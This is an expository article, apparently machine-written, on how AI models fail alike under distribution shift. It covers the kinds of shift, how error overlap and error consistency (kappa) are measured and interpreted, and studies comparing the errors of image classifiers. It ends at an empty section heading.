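# Shared failures of AI models under distribution shift

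## What it means for models to fail alike when data changes

AI models learn tasks such as labelling photographs or answering questions from examples, called training data. Developers usually test a model on examples that come from the same source but were not used in training. In use, the model receives inputs from other sources, and it tends to make more errors on them. Different models often make these errors on the same inputs, and sometimes they give the same wrong answer. These shared failures are relevant to how models generalise (how far what they learned applies to new cases) and to whether one model can catch another's mistakes.

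Most of the controlled evidence comes from image classifiers, which assign each picture a label such as "dog" or "chair". Many of them were trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. Most of the recent evidence comes from language models, but researchers seldom know how the test questions differ from the models' training text.

### Distribution shift and its main kinds

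Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it is tested or used on. Data from the same source as the training data are called in-distribution, and data from a different source are called out-of-distribution. Researchers usually measure a model's accuracy both on held-out in-distribution examples and on out-of-distribution ones, as Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) did for thousands of models in *Accuracy on the Line*.

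*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with realistic shifts, gives a more exact description. It treats all data as a mixture of domains, such as hospitals or regions. If domain 1 has the distribution P₁ and makes up a share q₁ of the training data, and so on for the other domains, the training distribution is q₁P₁ + q₂P₂ + … . A shift is a change in these shares. If the test domains had a share of zero in training, the model faces places or sources it has never seen. If every test domain occurred in training but in different proportions, the model may do well on average but badly on a domain that was rare in training. Many real cases combine the two.

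Some shifts also introduce inputs that the model has no correct answer for. A classifier that chooses between "ape" and "bear" can correctly label an ape of an unfamiliar breed, but neither label fits a house number. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) separate shifts that preserve the labels from shifts that bring in new classes. Only the first kind matters here, because a failure is informative only where the model could have succeeded. They add that no objective line marks where variation in the data stops being in-distribution.

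The mildest shift comes from collecting a test set again. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) gathered 10,000 new images from the same photo site as the originals and from a similar period, and gave paid labellers the original instructions. Accuracy still fell by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points, with the best model dropping from 83% to 72%. Keeping only the easiest candidate images restored the original accuracies almost exactly, so the researchers attribute the drop to the new images being slightly harder.

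Researchers can also create a shift deliberately by corrupting images. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced ImageNet-C, which applies corruptions such as noise and blur to existing test images at several strengths. This was a clear shift for models trained on clean photographs, but it is a much smaller one for today's models. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that image collections scraped from the web already contain blur and compression artefacts, and they propose six new distortions as replacements. Whether a test set is out-of-distribution therefore depends on what the model was trained on as well as on the images.

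In *Beyond accuracy* (2020), Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann compared people with convolutional networks (image models that scan a picture with small, repeated filters). They tested both on line drawings and black silhouettes, which remove most of what a photograph contains, and on "cue conflict" images, which give one object the surface texture of another. People and networks were both right about 96% of the time on ordinary photographs, but on silhouettes the people averaged 75% and the networks 54%.

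A new hospital, region or camera changes many things at once. One WILDS dataset contains tissue slides from several hospitals, and the test slides come from a hospital absent from training, where staff stain and scan tissue differently. On another WILDS dataset, made up of satellite images, Koh and colleagues report 55.3% accuracy for the Americas and 32.8% for Africa. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, better isolated the effect of location. They trained a classifier on pictures from ten automatic wildlife cameras in the American Southwest and tested it at the same sites and at nine others in the region. The species were the same and occurred in similar proportions, but the error rate was 19% at the familiar sites and 41% at the new ones. *WildIng* (2026) studies a larger shift, using camera images from the African savanna as well as the American Southwest.

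The last kind of change is a rare combination of familiar things, such as a cow on a beach. Cows and beaches are both common in photographs but seldom appear together. Beery and colleagues gave a commercial image-tagging service a photo of a cow in a pasture, and it returned "cow" with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "beach" but no animal, and for another beach scene the closest label was "mammal".

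Results from one kind of shift may not hold for another. Koh and colleagues cite models that perform well on corrupted images but lose accuracy on a different dataset. Some shifts also do little damage. The same team examined several other datasets, including driving scenes from different locations, and left them out of their benchmark because accuracy did not fall appreciably. This was reasonable for a benchmark, but anyone judging from the well-known test sets will overestimate how often a change of data appreciably lowers accuracy.

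### Model categories

A model category is a group of models that share an architecture family, a training objective, training data or a developer. The architecture is the network's design, and the training objective is the task it learns to perform, such as predicting labels that people have supplied. These criteria can group the same models differently. For example, a ResNet and a transformer, which have different architectures, might both learn from ImageNet's labels, while a second ResNet learns from the same photographs without labels. The two ResNets share an architecture, the first ResNet and the transformer share a training objective, and all three share training data.

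Saying that "similar models fail alike" means little without specifying how the models are similar. The sixteen standard networks that Geirhos and colleagues compared with people had different architectures, but all were convolutional and trained on ImageNet. Any errors they share could come from the training data, the convolutional design, or both.

How researchers group language models often depends on what companies disclose. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) grouped models by company, base architecture and size. They had all three details for the openly released models on one public leaderboard, but architecture and size were not consistently available for the often proprietary models in their other datasets. The main label left for those models is the developer's name, which probably reflects several factors at once, since one company's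 models are likely to share data, code and training methods.

### Three senses of failing alike

A model's failure set is the set of test inputs it gets wrong. When writers say that two models fail alike, they may mean that the models lose similar amounts of accuracy after a shift, that their failure sets coincide, or that they give the same wrong answer where both fail. An invented example illustrates the differences. Three models correctly label five objects in ordinary photographs and are then tested on the five versions below.

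| Image after the shift | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouette of a bear | wrong: dog | bear | bear |
| Line drawing of a car | wrong: boat | car | car |
| Cow on a beach | cow | wrong: horse | wrong: dog |
| Blurred cat | cat | wrong: fox | wrong: rabbit |
| New photograph of a chair | chair | chair | chair |
| Correct | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Every model drops from five correct answers to three, a loss of 40 percentage points. Models A and B still have no failure in common. Models B and C fail on exactly the same two items, the cow and the cat, but never give the same wrong answer. If Model C had answered "horse" and "fox", as Model B did, the two would have failed alike in every sense.

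ResNet-152's accuracy fell from 78.3% on the original ImageNet images to 67.0% on the test set re-collected by Recht and colleagues. Inception-v3, which has a different design, fell from 78.0% to 66.1%. The losses are nearly equal, but these figures cannot show whether the two networks misclassified the same photographs. In principle, their errors might hardly overlap. As Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) note in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, two models with 50% accuracy may misclassify completely different samples.

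The three claims also can't be ranked so that each implies the ones below it. Suppose one model fails on ten images and another fails on forty, including those ten. Their accuracies differ widely, even though the worse model shares every failure of the better one. Two models might also rarely fail together but choose the same wrong answer whenever they do. If there are only two possible answers, such as tumour or no tumour, models that are both wrong must agree.

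Different studies measure different things, even when they use similar words. Recht and colleagues compared accuracies. Geirhos and colleagues asked whether models make errors on the same inputs, and their measure, error consistency, ignores which wrong answer a model gives. Goel and colleagues point out that two models that always give different wrong answers therefore count as perfectly consistent. Kim and colleagues examined which wrong answers the models gave.

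Researchers have to test whether models even lose similar amounts of accuracy when the data changes, rather than assume it. On the hospital slides, Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than a coin toss, to 95% at the new hospital.

### Why a shared weakness escapes comparison

Evaluators often compare models with one another, by ranking them on a leaderboard or by asking which of two gives better answers. These comparisons cannot reveal a weakness that all the tested models share, because it leaves the differences between them unchanged. For example, when Recht and colleagues tested models on a re-collected ImageNet test set, every model's accuracy fell by ten percentage points or more, but the order of the models stayed almost the same. A reader who saw only the ranking would have missed the drop. It was visible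 because people had checked the labels and the old scores were available for comparison.

The problem is worse when a model does the checking. Many developers now use one language model to judge another's answers. A judge that would have made the same mistake marks it as correct, and Kim and colleagues observed that judges inflate the scores of models weaker than themselves in this way. Goel and colleagues warn of shared blind spots for the same reason. Finding such a blind spot requires a reference from outside the group, such as verified answers, human observers or a model without the weakness. It also requires test inputs on which the weakness causes errors, and in-distribution tests may contain few of those.

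### Why shifted data is informative

Shifted data is useful partly because models make many errors on it. On 160 images, a model with 96% accuracy makes about six errors, too few to compare reliably with another model's six. At 54% accuracy, the networks' average on silhouettes, a model makes about 74. Accuracy can also be too low, so Geirhos and colleagues require that it be neither perfect nor at chance level. The errors of a model that is only guessing give no information about how it works.

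Shifted data also separates cues that coincide in training. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* with pictures of stars and moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller, so a network could solve the task by shape, by counting white pixels or by position. Nobody could tell which rule it had learned by testing it on more images with the same layout. When the researchers broke the link between object and position, accuracy fell to random guessing because the network had relied on position. Position was a shortcut, which is a cue that predicts the label in training data but stops doing so after a shift.

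Several networks could perform equally well on the original task while relying on different cues. After the change, those that rely on position would all fail on the relocated objects, while one that relies on shape would not. Researchers therefore treat overlapping failures as a clue to what models have learned, though some images may be hard for any model, whatever cue it uses.

### The difficulty with language models

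All of this assumes that someone knows the training data, which is mostly untrue for language models. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) names plausible shifts such as changes of language, subject domain and task. But a page of specialist jargon is out-of-distribution only if the model did not learn from similar pages, and outsiders generally cannot check whether it did.

Disclosure has become worse in some respects. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, and the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. Training data was among the most opaque topics, and no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlaps with the tests it reports. Companies that release their models' weights (the numbers that make a model run) are not necessarily more transparent overall. Alibaba, DeepSeek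 and Meta all release weights and all score in the bottom half, according to the project's summary page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

The EU's AI Act now obliges providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content, as described in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Five days later, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that most providers name Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which version they used, and that none lists the specific websites it crawled. AIAL's running tally, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since reached 80 summaries, with 46 more models that appear to lack one. The summaries for OpenAI's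 GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 both get a D+ for usefulness. A few open projects, such as the Swiss model Apertus, get an A+, so technical limits don't explain the low grades.

Researchers have found partial ways around this. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trains a small language model from scratch on simple machine-written stories presumed free of typos, then adds typos to a chosen share of the words. The kind and size of the shift are therefore known, but the model is far smaller than any in commercial use. For models that handle both images and text, *OODBench* (2026) estimates overlap statistically. It concludes with 95% confidence that at least 90% of open models have an overlap of no more than 5% with its reference images. For closed models, it has to extrapolate from the open ones.

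Most studies of shared errors in language models don't establish that the test data differ from the training data. Kim and colleagues, for example, took their multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge that has been public since 2020, so some of the models may have seen some of the questions in training. If many models make the same error on such a test, they share a failure, but nobody outside the companies that trained them can say with confidence that a distribution shift caused it.

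## How the overlap between two models' errors is measured

Suppose two image classifiers, A and B, label the same 1,000 shifted images. Model A gets 200 wrong, and model B gets 300 wrong, including 150 that A also gets wrong. These counts are enough to calculate the main measures of whether two models fail together.

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 650 | 150 | 800 |
| A wrong | 50 | 150 | 200 |
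| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

### Failure overlap

Failure overlap is the number of inputs that both models get wrong, divided by the number that at least one gets wrong. Both models fail on 150 of the images and at least one fails on 350, so the overlap is 150/350, or 0.43. Statisticians call this ratio the Jaccard index, or intersection over union. It is 0 if the models share no failures and 1 if they fail on exactly the same inputs.

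Some overlap would occur by chance. If the errors were independent, model B would fail on 30% of A's 200 failures, the same rate as on all images. The models would then share 60 of the 440 images on which at least one fails, an overlap of 0.14. This is an independence baseline, the overlap expected from models that share nothing relevant. The measured overlap is about three times as high.

Raw overlap is misleading under distribution shift because it rises with the models' error rates even when their errors are independent. If two models fail independently, each with error rate e, both fail on a share e² of the images and at least one fails on 2e − e². Their expected overlap is the first share divided by the second, or e/(2 − e), which is 0.11 at 20% error and 0.33 at 50% error. A shift that raised both error rates from 20% to 50% would therefore triple the overlap without making the models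 any more alike.

### Error consistency

Error consistency corrects for this. Geirhos and colleagues adapted it from Cohen's kappa, a statistic introduced in 1960 to measure agreement between two people who sort the same items. The calculation starts with observed agreement, the share of images that both models get right or both get wrong. In the example, this is (650 + 150)/1,000, or 0.80.

Next comes the agreement that independent models with the same accuracies would reach. If p₁ and p₂ are the accuracies, both models are right by chance on a share p₁p₂ of the images and both wrong on (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). For accuracies of 0.8 and 0.7 the sum is 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62. Error consistency, written κ (kappa), is then

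κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.80 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) = 0.47.

The two models have a kappa of 0.47, which means their agreement exceeds chance by 47% of the gap between chance and perfect agreement. Independent errors give a kappa of 0 on average, and a negative kappa means the models fail together less often than expected by chance.

Despite its name, the measure also counts joint successes, which make up 650 of the 800 agreements here. This matters less than it seems because, with the accuracies fixed, each additional joint failure brings an additional joint success. The example has 90 more joint failures than the 60 expected by chance, and 90 more joint successes than the 560 expected. Together, these make up the difference of 0.18 in the formula. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) accordingly describes kappa as a chance-corrected covariance, a measure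 of how far the two models' successes and failures vary together.

Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) give a more intuitive interpretation of kappa in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. They suppose that one model copies the other's result, right or wrong, on some share of the inputs and succeeds or fails independently on the rest. If the two models are equally accurate, kappa equals the share of copied results. For example, if both models have 20% error and one copies half of the other's results, kappa is 0.5 and failure overlap is 0.43. At 50% error with the same amount of copying, kappa is still 0.5, but failure overlap is 0.60. If the accuracies differ, the interpretation depends on which model is assumed to copy. In the 1,000-image example, B would have to copy 56% of A's results, or A 43% of B's. Real models do not see each other's answers, so copying is only a way to interpret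 kappa.

Kappa can change even when the cause of the shared failures stays the same. Suppose two models have a flaw that makes both fail on the same 100 of 1,000 images, and that on the other 900 each fails independently 10% of the time. Kappa is then 0.47. If a shift raises the independent error rate to 40%, kappa falls to 0.13. The flaw still affects the same 100 images, but it now accounts for a much smaller share of the errors. According to *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, the main objection to kappa in medicine and other fields that use it to compare human raters has been that it depends on how common each outcome is. Geirhos and colleagues also write that kappa "corrects for accuracy but is not independent from it". A change in kappa across a shift is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the models' accuracies.

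### Why the range of kappa depends on accuracy

Accuracy also limits how high or low kappa can be. Models A and B make different numbers of errors, so they can't fail on exactly the same inputs. In the table below, their accuracies are fixed and only the number of joint failures varies.

| Joint failures | Failure overlap | Observed agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the minimum) | 0 | 0.50 | −0.32 |
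| 60 (expected by chance) | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0 |
| 150 (the example) | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| 200 (the maximum) | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.74 |

For two models with accuracies p₁ and p₂, observed agreement can't exceed 1 − |p₁ − p₂| or fall below |p₁ + p₂ − 1|. Putting these limits into the formula for kappa gives its bounds. Kappa reaches its upper bound when the dominance probability (the chance that the less accurate model is right where the more accurate one is wrong) is zero. It can equal 1 only if the accuracies are equal, and −1 only if both models are right exactly half the time.

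The measure stops working at extreme accuracies. If only one model makes no errors, the observed and expected agreement both equal the other model's accuracy, so kappa is 0 regardless of what that accuracy is. If both models make no errors, the formula divides by zero.

The bounds on kappa matter most when the two observers differ in accuracy. Athreya and Malladi tested 45 vision models on silhouettes and found that 34 were more accurate than the human observers, but only four of those matched the error consistency between people. They conclude that accuracy and human-like errors are separate properties. However, the bounds may explain some of the shortfall. A model with 95% accuracy cannot have a kappa above 0.27 with a person who is right 75% of the time, even if it errs only on images that the person also gets wrong. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral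 Alignment of Vision Models*, calculated the limit for a whole benchmark of distorted images. The highest possible average kappa with the human observers was 0.674, which required an accuracy of 67%, and the limit fell towards zero as accuracy approached 100%.

Klein and colleagues recommend that the reference observer be right on about half the inputs. Kappa then equals the share of copied results, whatever the other observer's accuracy. Where this isn't practical, reports of kappa should at least include both accuracies, since a kappa of 0.25 may be close to the maximum for one pair of models and far below it for another.

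### How uncertain a measured value is

The 1,000 images are a sample, and another 1,000 from the same source would give a somewhat different kappa. Klein and colleagues estimate this variation by bootstrapping, which treats the measured data as a stand-in for the source. The analyst draws 1,000 images at random from the 1,000 tested, returning each one before the next draw, so some images appear several times and others not at all. Each image keeps both models' results. The analyst calculates kappa for this new set, repeats the procedure many times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the values. For models A and B, this range should be about 0.41 to 0.53, based on a standard large-sample formula that gives similar results.

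Many experiments with human observers use far fewer images. Geirhos and colleagues used 160 line drawings and 160 silhouettes, compared with 1,280 cue-conflict images. With 160 images and the same proportions as in the example, the interval for kappa would widen to about 0.32 to 0.63. Both models would fail on only 24 images. If they both failed on 19 instead, with the same accuracies, kappa would be 0.31 rather than 0.47. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many images.

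Klein and colleagues found the same in simulations. With a true kappa of 0.5, the interval still spanned about 0.2 at 400 images, roughly the gap between people and models on model-vs-human, a widely used benchmark of distorted images. The intervals were wider for accuracies near 0% or 100%. In small samples at these accuracies, the estimates were also too low on average, because one of the models made no errors in some resampled sets, which gives a kappa of 0.

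A measured kappa could also be due to chance alone. To test for this, Geirhos and colleagues simulated about 88 million results for pairs of independent observers at many combinations of accuracies, and marked the range that contained 95% of the kappa values. For the accuracies of A and B, that range is about −0.15 to 0.15 with 160 images, so even a small test would show that their errors are related, though not how strongly or whether A is closer to B than to some third model. Geirhos and colleagues also warn that the interval formula from Cohen's original work is wrong and that influential publications still use it.

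Klein and colleagues applied their method to published results for 52 vision models on model-vs-human. The main finding held, as people were still more consistent with one another than with the models. But every model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. On Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks models by how closely they resemble the brain, any of the top ten models could have been the second best by error consistency. The researchers recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer and accuracies of around 75%, and no higher than 90%. The 75% target fits poorly with their advice about a reference observer who is right half the time. An accuracy of 50% makes kappa easier to interpret, but experiments with people usually aim for 75% because participants lose motivation if they fail too often.

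In a study of many models, the choice of models is a further source of uncertainty. Among 38 models there are 703 pairs, but these are not independent observations, because each model appears in 37 pairs and an unusual model affects all of them. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, therefore estimate this uncertainty by resampling the models and rebuilding the pairs from each new set. Estimating the uncertainty from the choice of test questions requires resampling the questions as well.

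### Whether models give the same wrong answer

Error consistency ignores which wrong answers the models give, so researchers also use the same-wrong-answer rate. This is the share of joint failures, inputs that both models get wrong, on which they give the same wrong answer. If A and B choose among four labels and give the same wrong one on 90 of their 150 joint failures, the rate is 90/150, or 0.60. Kim and colleagues use this measure for language models. They restrict it to joint failures because two accurate models agree on most questions by both being right.

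The chance level depends on the number of options. With k options, k − 1 are wrong, so two models that each choose a wrong option at random agree with probability 1/(k − 1). This is 1/3 with four options and 1/9 with ten. In one dataset that Kim and colleagues used, questions had between three and ten options, and the average chance level was 0.127. The same agreement rate can therefore be close to chance on one test and well above it on another.

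These chance levels assume that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen, which is rarely true. Suppose a question has three wrong options, and models that fail choose one of them 80% of the time and each of the other two 10% of the time. Two models choosing independently would then agree on 66% of their joint failures (0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01), about twice the one-third chance level.

*Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (Xu, Bikakis and colleagues, 2025) introduced misclassification agreement, which corrects for part of this. It applies kappa to the labels the two models give on their joint failures, and calculates the expected agreement from how often each model uses each label on those failures. In the example, each model might answer "dog" 75 times, "cat" 45 times, and "boat" and "car" 15 times each on the 150 joint failures. If the models chose labels independently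 at these rates, their expected agreement would be 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.36. Their observed agreement is 0.60, so misclassification agreement is (0.60 − 0.36)/(1 − 0.36), or about 0.38. If both models had answered "dog" more often, the same observed agreement would have given a lower score.

This correction is too small when there are few labels, because it ignores that both models have ruled out the correct label on a joint failure, which leaves fewer labels to disagree about. For four equally common labels, the formula expects agreement of 1/4, but independent models that choose wrong labels at random agree 1/3 of the time, so they would score 0.11 even though their errors are unrelated. With the 16 labels of model-vs-human, the bias is less than 0.01. With two labels, the measure is useless because jointly wrong models always agree. The measure also suits image labels better than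 multiple-choice tests, because "dog" means the same thing for every image, while option B is a different answer on every question.

Tieman and Markou estimate a separate baseline for each multiple-choice question. When they compare two models, they use the other 36 models to estimate how often wrong answers to that question coincide. They also ask each model every question five times, since a language model's answers can vary, and compare all 25 pairings of one model's answers with the other's. Their score divides the number of cases in which both models give the same wrong answer by the number in which at least one is wrong. In the 1,000-image example this would be 90/350, or 0.26, which is the failure overlap multiplied by the same-wrong-answer rate. A wrong answer that nearly every model gives raises the baseline as much as the score, so the corrected figure shows how much more two models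 share wrong answers than models in general do, and cannot reveal a flaw that all the models have.

Error consistency and misclassification agreement can differ greatly for the same pair of models. On model-vs-human, Xu and colleagues found pairs with high error consistency and low misclassification agreement, mostly on heavily distorted images where both models had low accuracy. These models failed on the same images but gave different wrong answers. Other pairs had the opposite pattern, mostly where accuracy was high and joint failures were rare. Misclassification agreement is unreliable when it is based on only a few joint failures, and for this reason Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, found it less informative on nearly undistorted images. Both measures change as a distortion becomes stronger, so an average over all strengths may hide the differences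 between them. For language models, Goel and colleagues' CAPA is a single measure that accounts for both accuracy and the choice of wrong answer.

If only summary data are available, researchers can compare the kinds of mistakes instead. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues propose class-level error similarity, which compares how two models' wrong labels are distributed across all images of one class, such as bears. It needs only a table of how often each model mistakes each class for every other class. The two models need not have been tested on the same images, so the measure doesn't show whether they failed on the same images.

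None of these measures can detect an error in the answer key. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 language models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of more than 12,000 questions. On seven questions, at least 36 models chose the same "wrong" answer. In six of these cases, the answer marked as correct was mistaken or more than one option was correct. Such cases were rare, and most of the questions that every model failed had a valid key. But mistakes in the test are most likely where the models agree most, so those questions are worth checking by hand.

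### What similar errors can and cannot show

Which measure to use depends on the question. If model B is meant to catch A's mistakes, the raw counts matter most. B fails on 150 of A's 200 failures, which is a problem whether the cause is a shared flaw or difficult images. Error consistency is better for testing whether two models have more in common than their accuracies imply. The same-wrong-answer rate and misclassification agreement matter when people treat agreement between models as a sign that an answer is right, because when models fail together but give different answers, people can at least see that something is wrong.

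Researchers often want to infer from similar errors that two systems work in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues argue that similar errors are necessary but not sufficient for this conclusion. They give the example of two sorting programs, Quicksort and Mergesort, which use different procedures but always produce the same sorted list, so comparing their outputs could not tell them apart.

Imagen is a text-to-image model that researchers adapted to classify images. Its error consistency with people was 0.31, the highest reported at the time, and one proposed explanation was that learning to generate images leads to more human-like vision. Wolff and colleagues noticed that Imagen shrinks its input to 64 × 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. They shrank the test images in the same way for a standard classifier that does not generate images, and its error consistency rose from 0.28 to 0.35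 without any change to the classifier itself. Blurring the images raised it to 0.37, compared with an average of 0.43 between two people. The researchers suggest that blurring works because human eyes also lose fine detail when a picture appears for only 200 milliseconds. If so, the errors became more similar because people and the model were missing the same information, which does not show that they process the remaining information alike.

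Two models might use the same strategy and still have a low kappa because their accuracies differ or because some of their errors are random. If a language model's answers vary between runs, even two runs of the same model won't agree perfectly. Before treating a low kappa as evidence of different strategies, a researcher should check the maximum kappa that the two accuracies allow and, where possible, how consistently each model answers the same inputs when run twice.

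Across several image and video datasets, Xu, Bikakis and colleagues found that pairs of models with similar errors tended to have similar internal activations (the numbers that a network computes on the way to its answer). But on a set of difficult natural photographs, the activations of convolutional networks resembled one another more than they resembled those of transformers, and neither error consistency nor misclassification agreement clearly separated the two groups. Comparing models' errors may therefore miss internal differences between them.

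## Whether image classifiers of the same category fail on the same images

Image classifiers of the same category tend to share more failures than classifiers of different categories, but the size of the difference depends on what defines the category. Networks with different designs still share most of their failures if they were trained on the same labelled photographs, while networks trained on different data with a different objective share noticeably fewer. Much of this evidence comes from ordinary test images, and direct comparisons on shifted images are rare.

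### Convolutional networks on drawings and silhouettes

In an early test from 2020, Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen ImageNet-trained convolutional networks on shifted images (cue-conflict images, line drawings and silhouettes). Pairs from the same architecture family, such as two ResNets, had higher error consistency on average than pairs from different families, but consistency was high for almost all pairs. In all three experiments, the networks agreed with one another more than people agreed with one another.

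The highest kappa, 0.793, was between two convolutional networks from different families, DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18. They failed on largely the same line drawings despite differing in depth (121 layers against 18) and in how their layers connect. This overlap is more certain than the pair's exact rank. Sixteen networks make 120 pairs, most of them across families, and the highest of 120 noisy estimates is probably somewhat too high. If both networks were right on about half of the 160 drawings, the 95% interval for this kappa would run from roughly 0.70 to 0.89, so some same-family pair may be just as consistent.

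On cue-conflict images, kappa averaged 0.331 between two people but only 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50. AlexNet, a much simpler network from 2012, had a kappa of 0.080 with people. The researchers also tested CORnet-S, a network that feeds its activity back into itself and was modelled on the primate visual system. Its kappa with people was 0.066, no better than ResNet-50's, but its kappa with ResNet-50 was 0.711, so it failed much as a standard network does.

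Geirhos and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks use fairly similar strategies whatever their architecture. The networks also had the same training data and objective, so their experiment can't show why the strategies are similar.

### Changing the training step by step

Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, varied more of these factors, but they used ImageNet test images without any shift. They compared each of 82 models with the same ResNet-50. For the main comparison they kept only models with an accuracy between 74% and 78%, so that differences in accuracy would not distort the result. For each pair, they measured the share of images that exactly one of the two models classified correctly. A larger share means that the two models' failures are less alike.

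On average, the share rose as the training became more different. It was smallest for a second ResNet-50 trained with a different random seed and larger for models with different hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). It rose further for different architectures, then objectives, then datasets. The table gives one or two examples of each, and its last two columns show the published figures converted to failure overlap and kappa.

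| Model compared with ResNet-50 | What differs | Accuracy | Only one model right | Failure overlap | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second ResNet-50 | random seed | 76.2% | 8.5% | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| ResNet-50 with 50% dropout | a hyperparameter | 75.0% | 9.7% | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| DenseNet-121 | architecture (convolutional) | 75.6% | 10.8% | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| ViT-B/16 | architecture (transformer) | 74.6% | 14.7% | 0.54 | 0.60 |
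| SimCLR | objective | 75.6% | 12.8% | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| CLIP-S | objective and data | 75.7% | 16.9% | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| ALIGN, zero-shot | objective and data | 75.5% | 23.0% | 0.35 | 0.37 |

SimCLR first learns without labels, by matching two altered copies of the same photograph, and then trains briefly on ImageNet's labels. CLIP and ALIGN learn to match pictures from the web with their captions. "Zero-shot" means ALIGN never trained on ImageNet's labels and chose the class name that best fitted the picture.

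In the first row, which serves as a baseline, two copies of the same ResNet trained on the same data both misclassify only 70% of the images that at least one of them gets wrong. Replacing one copy with a DenseNet lowers this to 63%, so most of the disagreement between a ResNet and a DenseNet would occur without any difference in architecture.

The order of the groups holds only on average. Some hyperparameter changes made more difference than some architecture changes. The transformer ViT-B/16 differed more from ResNet-50 than either model in the "objective" group did, and two models are too few to rank that group reliably. The gap between ALIGN and all the models trained only on ImageNet is much clearer.

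Ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models, can make use of this gap. When two models disagree, the ensemble usually follows the more confident one. An ensemble of ResNet-50 (76.5% accuracy) and ALIGN (75.5%) reached 83.4%, while an ensemble of two ResNet-50s reached only 77.3%. ResNet-50 and ALIGN were both right on about 65% of the images, and exactly one was right on another 23%, so an ensemble that always followed the correct model would have scored about 87%. The actual ensemble came fairly close because each model tended to be more confident than the other on the images that only it classified correctly.

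Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues also looked at which images the models disagreed on, and found that CLIP-S did better on classes of man-made things while ResNet-50 did better on animals and other natural classes. EfficientNet-B3, a convolutional network with a different design, also disagreed with ResNet-50, but with no such pattern by subject. The researchers suspect that the split between CLIP-S and ResNet-50 comes from CLIP's training images, which its developers collected independently and in a very different way.

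### Architecture or training data

These results conflict less than they seem to. Geirhos and colleagues found that architecture mattered little, but they tested only convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues also found fairly small differences among such networks. The larger differences appear with transformers and with models trained on other data, which Geirhos and colleagues did not test.

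It is harder to say whether training data is the main cause. ALIGN differs from ResNet-50 in its data, objective and architecture, and it was not trained on ImageNet's labels. The missing labels alone account for part of the difference in errors. When the researchers trained a final layer on ImageNet's labels on top of ALIGN, the share of images that only one of the two models got right fell from 23.0% to 16.8%. ALIGN's accuracy also rose, to 84.7%, which complicates the comparison, but kappa increased too, from 0.37 to 0.47. Some of the errors that set a zero-shot model apart may come from its not having been trained on how ImageNet's makers assigned labels.

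A better test of the effect of training data keeps the training objective the same. BiT is a large ResNet that Google trained to predict labels for JFT, its internal photograph collection, and then trained further on ImageNet. On 15.9% of the images, only one of BiT and the standard ResNet-50 was right, and their kappa was 0.51. EfficientNet-B3 has a different design and nearly the same accuracy as BiT (81% against 83%), but it was trained only on ImageNet, and its kappa with ResNet-50 was 0.66. Extra data therefore seems to have changed the failures more than a new convolutional design did. BiT is also much bigger than ResNet-50, however, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data either.

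Training on more pictures doesn't seem to change a model's failures much unless those pictures were collected in another way. A small transformer pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, the larger collection from which the usual ImageNet was drawn, differed from ResNet-50 on 12.5% of the images. ViT-B/16, which was trained only on the usual ImageNet, differed on 14.7%. This comparison involves only one model of each kind, and the two differ in size.

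### Overlap within eight groups of models

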